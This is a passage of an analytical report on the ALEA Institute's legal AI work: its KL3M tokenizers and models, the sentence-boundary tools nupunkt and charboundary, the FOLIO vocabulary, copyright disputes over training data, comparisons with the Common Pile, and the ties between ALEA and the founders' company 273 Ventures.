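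The founders may also have compared their tokenizer with the wrong one, because they identify GPT-4o's tokenizer as cl100k_base, which belongs to the older GPT-4. The result for Llama 3 is nearly the same and is not affected by this possible error. Each test set had only 20 to 100 documents, and the founders measured token counts without testing whether their tokenizer makes a model more accurate. The reduction in tokens is probably real but modest.

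A second group of tokenizers, meant for correcting errors, limits tokens to three or four characters. Ordinary tokenizers may split a misspelled word quite differently from the correct one, which makes the correction harder for a model to learn. The correction model uses a tokenizer from this second group.

### Finding the end of a legal sentence

Legal search tools often split documents into passages before giving them to a language model. Full stops in abbreviations make this difficult. In a contract that refers to "Sec. 4.3(c)", ordinary software may end the sentence too early and separate a bonus clause from the tax rule that limits it.

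ALEA released two free programs for finding where sentences end in legal text. Nupunkt extends Punkt, an older method that learns abbreviations from unlabelled text, and adds more than 4,000 legal and financial abbreviations. Charboundary learns from labelled examples and looks at the characters around each possible sentence ending. In *Precise Legal Sentence Boundary Detection for Retrieval at Scale*, Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito (2025) tested both programs for precision (the share of detected endings that were real) and recall (the share of real endings that were detected).

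| Test documents | Nupunkt precision | Nupunkt recall | Charboundary (large) precision | Charboundary (large) recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEA's own benchmark | 91.8% | 77.8% | 63.7% | 84.7% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 84.7% | 42.9% | 95.0% | 65.8% |
| Cybercrime cases | 90.1% | 43.9% | 96.8% | 76.2% |
| Veterans' appeals | 98.7% | 44.0% | 96.3% | 81.3% |
| Intellectual property cases | 91.2% | 44.2% | 95.4% | 83.4% |

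The founders emphasise nupunkt's overall precision of 91.1%, compared with 62.1% for a widely used version of Punkt, and its speed of 10 million characters per second. But nupunkt missed more than half of the real sentence endings in each of the four outside test sets, where Punkt found over 80%. The founders accept some missed endings because they think a false split does more damage in legal search, but missed endings produce longer passages that may mix unrelated points. Charboundary looks like the better choice for court decisions unless speed is essential, although each outside set had only 20 documents.

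ALEA's own benchmark supplied about 87% of the labelled sentences. The founders had GPT-4o mark the sentence endings and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet correct them, then used the same dataset to train charboundary. This is in tension with ALEA's principles, because Fairly Trained's conditions extend to any outside model that generates training data, and neither of these models is known to meet them. The labels only mark where sentences end, so the copyright risk is slight, but charboundary would probably not qualify for the certificate that KL3M received.

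Michael Bommarito's account on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists 23 packages. At least 14 clearly belong to ALEA's projects, including nupunkt, charboundary and the software for downloading KL3M data. Publishing these packages does not mean he wrote all the code, but it suggests that much of ALEA's software depends on one person for updates.

### FOLIO, a shared vocabulary for law

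Law firms, courts and software companies often use different words for the same thing, which makes it hard to combine their records. FOLIO provides a standard list of more than 18,000 legal concepts, each with a permanent identifier, and translations into ten languages. Programs that label a concept differently can use its identifier to match their records.

FOLIO was previously called SOLI, the Standard for Open Legal Information. ALEA Institute's *FOLIO* credits the contributors to "a related project" under the MIT licence but does not name the project. That project is most likely the legal matter standard of the SALI Alliance, an industry group that developed common codes for describing legal work. ALEA therefore seems to have inherited much of FOLIO's content, as it did with the KL3M models.

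One entry in FOLIO, the legal vocabulary, is "Actor/Player", the concept for people and organisations involved in legal matters. Its identifier, R8CdMpOM0RmyrgCCvbpiLS0, stays the same whatever label a program shows. FOLIO also defines relationships between concepts, so a program can start from Actor/Player, follow the relationship "drafted" and retrieve the kinds of things an actor may draft. The vocabulary is free under CC BY, and ALEA runs a public service that lets other software look up entries.

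In August 2025, Legal Tech News' *Legal Matter Standard Project FOLIO Plans New Features, LLM-Powered Tools* reported that ALEA had released new features and expected to add automatic document tagging within months. It is unclear whether the tagging tool has been released. ALEA Institute's *FOLIO Python Library* describes a related function, in which a language model matches a phrase such as "redline lease agreement" to FOLIO concepts.

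ALEA tested that function in March 2026 with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The test used only five queries and reported speed, price and the number of results, but not how many were correct. It is therefore better evidence of active maintenance than of quality. It also shows ALEA relying on commercial models for a task that the KL3M models are poorly suited to because they lack instruction training.

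### Use and upkeep

Public figures suggest a small audience. ALEA's model pages have shown 126 downloads in a month for kl3m-002-170m and 35 for kl3m-003-1.7b. ALEA had 54 models on Hugging Face in late 2025, many of them tokenizers or checkpoints, and the newest text generators had between 16 and 38 downloads each. It has 44 code repositories on GitHub, where FOLIO has 45 stars, nupunkt 32 and the KL3M data software 22. Stars are a weak measure of use because people can star software they never run, and a company can rely on software without starring it.

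*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a collection of public domain and openly licensed text, cites the KL3M data paper. So does *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the copyright risk of any language model. A citation does not mean the researchers used the data. It is also unclear whether any law firm, court or company relies on ALEA's models or FOLIO. The unnamed law firms that Katz mentioned in 2024 were customers of 273 Ventures.

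There is better evidence that ALEA maintains its software than its data. ALEA was still working on the FOLIO library in 2026, but the last known full count of the document collection is from April 2025. The founders call the collection a "living" dataset with no definite end. Courts, agencies and companies have produced twenty months of new documents since that count, and it is unclear how many ALEA has added.

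## How ALEA sets itself apart from commercial AI developers and legal AI vendors

Unlike most commercial developers, ALEA is a nonprofit, gives its work away, and collects only text that it believes the law or a licence allows it to use. Some companies share some of these traits. The French company PleIAs also publishes a dataset of public domain and openly licensed text, and the founders' company, 273 Ventures, gives away software that runs on other companies' models.

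### Consent and uncompensated copying

The founders direct their harshest criticism at the developers of general-purpose models. Bommarito and colleagues object to the "uncompensated non-consensual redistribution of intellectual property", and say that many large AI companies openly aim to displace the people whose work they use. They also note that some developers claim fair use while buying licences from publishers, and treat those licences as an admission that the owners have rights. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a company may pay just to avoid a lawsuit or to get more convenient access.

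ALEA's founders directly answer the policy argument of only one company, OpenAI. OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The founders reply that fair payment to creators is unlikely to slow AI significantly because so much public and private money has gone into it.

Even a rich developer would have trouble finding and negotiating with millions of authors, many of whom wrote a few paragraphs on a website years ago. The copyright scholar Sag (2025) argues that content licensing cannot solve AI's training-data problem. The founders mention a compulsory licence, which would avoid the negotiations by letting anyone use a work for a set fee. This would address their complaint about payment but not the one about consent, because owners could not refuse.

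ALEA's own collection also falls short of the ideal of consent. ALEA does not appear to pay any authors, and most government documents can be used without anyone's permission. Its largest source is EDGAR filings, which companies had to publish by law, probably without ever considering AI training. The Common Pile team, which built a similar dataset, concedes in *The Common Pile v0.1* that even an open licence does not necessarily mean the owner had AI training in mind. ALEA's claim is more convincing as one about legal permission than as one about consent.

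### The charges against Dolma and Common Corpus

The founders also criticise Dolma, a large English dataset of mostly web text from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation. They say its creators acknowledged that the law was changing but still distributed copyrighted text, partly because its sources were "already being used" to train large models. The founders call this circular reasoning that puts convenience and leaderboard rankings ahead of legal and ethical concerns.

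The founders are right that one developer's use of a text does not give the next developer permission. The best defence of Dolma is its openness, since outsiders can study what a model learned from its training text only if they can see that text. Dolma's creators do not seem to have answered the charge. Their lead author, Luca Soldaini, later joined the Common Pile team. That team supports the founders' point by noting that Dolma's open licence covers the collection as a whole and leaves the copyright in each document with its owner.

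The charge against PleIAs' Common Corpus is more serious, because PleIAs says it uses only uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text. The founders complain that PleIAs gave no substantive description of how it checked copyright. They also say, without giving examples or figures, that "even a cursory examination" turns up a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material.

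They were citing a 2024 paper about filtering toxic text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the dataset, appeared two months after their criticism. It does not mention the criticism, but it describes the team's checks. When Langlais and colleagues could not rely on a library's or museum's assurance that an old work was in the public domain, they looked at the author's lifetime and the work's date. For scientific papers, they relied on the licence labels in OpenAlex, a research catalogue. They also record the source and licence for "the vast majority" of the corpus.

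This answers the complaint about missing documentation but not the claim about what the dataset contains. The Common Pile team partly supports the founders on the claim about contents. It rejected OpenAlex because the catalogue's licence labels are known to be inaccurate. It also rejected YouTube Commons, another part of Common Corpus, because of "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since Common Corpus includes Wikipedia, whose share-alike licence ALEA considers too restrictive.

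The people involved have closer ties than the criticism suggests. Langlais and Jillian Bommarito both helped to write a guide to best practice for open datasets. Langlais and colleagues say they followed that guide, and they describe KL3M's licensing as "strictly permissive".

### How the collection compares with the Common Pile

Researchers from EleutherAI, several universities and other organisations released the Common Pile in June 2025. It is the most useful comparison because they tested KL3M directly.

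| | KL3M | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 16, mostly company filings, court records, government documents and patents | 30, including research papers, code, books, forums, wikis and government documents |
| Size by the Common Pile team's count | 3 TB | 7.6 TB |
| Text ready for training | 579.8 billion tokens | 1.8 TB, or roughly 460 billion tokens |
| Share-alike text, such as Wikipedia | Excluded | Included |
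| Company filings from EDGAR | Included | Not among the sources |
| Largest documented model | 3.7 billion parameters, trained on the earlier Kelvin Legal DataPack | 7 billion parameters |

Without source code, the Common Pile and KL3M are about the same size. The Common Pile team calls its dataset "much larger", but about 4.8 of its 7.6 terabytes are code, and the team discarded roughly 95% of that code before training. The collections differ mainly in variety, since the Common Pile includes forum discussions, textbooks and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos, and ALEA has almost nothing like these.

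ALEA rejects share-alike licences, which the Common Pile accepts, but the Common Pile team is stricter about material still under copyright. It requires an explicit open licence, and company filings probably would not qualify.

To compare the quality of the text, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset, and tested them on seven sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense. The model trained on KL3M had the lowest average score, 36.2%. The models trained on Common Corpus and the Common Pile averaged 37.6% and 40.8%, and the one trained on FineWeb, a collection of unlicensed web text, averaged 43.7%. The gap between KL3M and FineWeb was widest on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict what is likely to happen next in everyday situations. Regulations and court records rarely describe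 such situations.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ALEA. Few of the questions were about law, and the Common Pile team had used the same tests to decide how much of each of its own sources to include. The team describes KL3M as almost entirely government documents, which does not match the full collection, so the team may have trained on only part of KL3M. But the low score is plausible, because when the team set the mix for its own models, it used only a quarter of its patents and federal government publications, two kinds of text that ALEA has in large amounts.

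### Open release and proprietary legal products

ALEA sets itself apart from legal AI vendors implicitly, through what it releases. The founders do not criticise any vendor by name in their 2025 paper, and neither Michael Bommarito nor ALEA appears to have done so elsewhere. When comparing KL3M with other legal resources, the founders choose two academic datasets, Pile of Law and MultiLegalPile, and object that those datasets' non-commercial licences prevent practical use. The founders' principles on copyright put them on the side of a major vendor, Thomson Reuters, in its case against ROSS Intelligence.

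273 Ventures had a clearer selling point against vendors. In April 2024 LawNext presented KL3M as the first large language model built entirely from scratch for the legal market. Vendors more often build on another company's model. OpenAI's start-up fund was an early investor in Harvey, one of the best-known legal AI companies, and its rival Legora runs on Microsoft's cloud, according to the Law Gazette. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, advises them to find out which model a product uses, for privacy and security reasons. The same advice applies to copyright, because a firm that objects to how OpenAI trained its models does not avoid the problem by buying them through a vendor.

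Some vendors have started training models too. Practice Source's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* describes Harvey's work and reports that Thomson Reuters is training open-source models on its own legal information. This is post-training, which means adapting a model that another developer has pre-trained. It can give a vendor more control, but it does not change what the original developer copied.

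The legal AI market is very large compared with ALEA's few dozen monthly downloads per model. Harvey's valuation reached $8 billion in 2025, and Clio bought the legal research company vLex for $1 billion, according to LawNext's *The 10 Legal Tech Trends That Defined 2025* (2026). LexisNexis wants its assistant, Protégé, to automate 15–20% of lawyers' tasks by 2028. In April 2026, Manifest OS raised money at a $750 million valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Legal Firm Manifest OS Raises Funds at $750 Million Value* (2026). The large AI companies now compete with the legal vendors they supply. Anthropic announced its own legal product in February 2026, according to Xira's *Anthropic’s Legal Plug In* (2026).

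Open release could reduce dependence on one supplier and help new companies get hold of case law. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey’s defensible compliance moat* illustrates the danger of such dependence with the "prohibitive" cost of switching if Harvey raised its prices. On access to case law, a passage from AI Law Librarians, reposted by beSpacific, recounts ROSS's complaint that it had to buy cases piecemeal because Thomson Reuters withheld its collection of public law. Another start-up, Ravel Law, worked with Harvard's law library to scan every opinion in the library's printed volumes. ALEA now distributes about 6.9 million documents from the Caselaw Access Project, which grew out of that scanning.

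Vendors' best reply is that free data and models are not a finished product. Activant Capital, an investment firm, points out that a law firm needs expensive chips, specialist staff, a way to test the model and security accreditation to run its own advanced model. Established publishers also have material that ALEA cannot give away. Sacra's *Glean for law* attributes the strength of Westlaw and LexisNexis partly to their handmade annotations, the kind of private editorial work that ALEA's copyright rules exclude.

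### Can models trained on permitted text compete?

The founders concede that their dataset "alone may not cover all use cases". They suggest combining it with other licensed text to build high-performing models, and consider it a good foundation for small or specialised ones.

The Common Pile team has shown that permitted text can be used to train a reasonably capable general model. It trained two versions of a model called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 54.7% across eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, compared with 53.4% for Meta's first Llama model of the same size and training length. With 2 trillion tokens, Comma averaged 57.4% and Llama 2 55.8%. Avoiding unlicensed text therefore did little harm to overall performance at this scale, although Comma was clearly weaker on some tests of common sense.

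But those Llama models date from 2023. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model from 2025, averaged 71.3%. Its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and the Common Pile team cautions that the difference in training makes the comparison unreliable. The difference in training data still matters for the objection, because permitted text is scarce. Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens, which Langlais and colleagues say is only enough to train small models.

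Legal vendors can build on much stronger models than Comma. Activant Capital lists June 2026 scores on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, of 88.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 80% for the best open-weight models. Developers have since released newer models. ALEA has not published LegalBench scores for KL3M, but its models are much smaller and had little or no training in following instructions, so they are very unlikely to match a vendor's product at legal research or drafting.

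Small models could still be useful for narrow, repetitive jobs. In *The Claude Native Law Firm*, the software company Zuva compares specialised legal tools to a rice cooker, which does fewer things than a pot but does them more consistently. But Zuva is defending its own kind of product, and a specialised tool can also run on a large general model. ALEA's model for correcting scanned text is a better example of what a small model might do, because the task needs little general knowledge and a firm could run the model on its own computers.

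### 273 Ventures and KAOS

273 Ventures, the founders' company, provides some of the best evidence for the capability objection. It is still active, and in 2026 it published the Kelvin Agentic OS (KAOS), a free toolkit for building AI agents that work with legal documents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps.

273 Ventures' *Agentic runtime with persistent memory for KAOS* demonstrates the software on five non-disclosure agreements. The agent reads them, puts their main terms in a table and checks its answer against the original text. The whole task takes about 40 seconds and costs about nine cents. The agent uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 by default. The company also tested an OpenAI model successfully, but does not mention KL3M or ALEA.

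This choice is awkward for founders who object to how developers trained practically all existing models. It suggests that KL3M was not good enough to be the default for this work, and customers do not get the assurance about training data that 273 Ventures once sold with the Kelvin Legal DataPack. It does not refute the founders' argument, since someone can use the best available tool while trying to build a better-sourced one.

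KAOS shares some of ALEA's other priorities. Legaltech Hub's *KAOS by 273Ventures* describes a platform that can run entirely on the user's own systems, works with many models, and keeps software with strong share-alike licences out of its essential parts. However, the default demonstration sends the text of the agreements to Anthropic, so a firm would have to substitute a local model to keep its documents in-house.

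### A nonprofit with commercial users

In practice, ALEA lets competitors use its material on equal terms, whereas a commercial developer can keep its data and charge for it. LLM Reference summarises ALEA's mission as open research and education in support of "socially, economically, and environmentally sustainable futures". ALEA does not present its nonprofit status as opposition to business. Its founders reject non-commercial licences, and it offers FOLIO to software vendors.

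273 Ventures is one of the companies that could benefit. Its known ties to ALEA are the shared founders, the donated models and the name KL3M, but their work also overlaps. 273 Ventures publishes connectors to the Federal Register, EDGAR and other government sources that ALEA collects. It has also sold a billing service that assigns codes from the SALI Alliance's legal matter standard, according to Legaltech Hub's *AI Billing Compliance by 273Ventures*. FOLIO probably grew out of that standard. It is unclear whether 273 Ventures uses ALEA's data or FOLIO in its products, or whether any money passes between them.

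There is a good public case for this arrangement, because a dataset or legal vocabulary that ALEA improves may save money for a legal aid group or a rival vendor as well as for 273 Ventures. The open licences are the strongest known safeguard, because the company cannot reserve the released material for itself. The founders could still favour a source that their company needs over one more useful to the public, or give the company early notice of a release. There is no evidence that they have done either.

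ALEA is inconsistent in disclosing its connection to 273 Ventures. It credits the company on its model pages, but the 2025 paper lists only ALEA and academic posts as the founders' affiliations and includes no conflict-of-interest statement. The paper also calls two of the donated models "our" models without mentioning that 273 Ventures developed them, so a reader could easily miss that the founders have a business in the same field.

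If ALEA is a federally recognised charity, US law forbids it from serving private interests more than incidentally. A full annual tax return would show whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and list certain dealings with insiders. Very small charities, however, may file a shorter form that omits both. ALEA does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy or named any independent directors.
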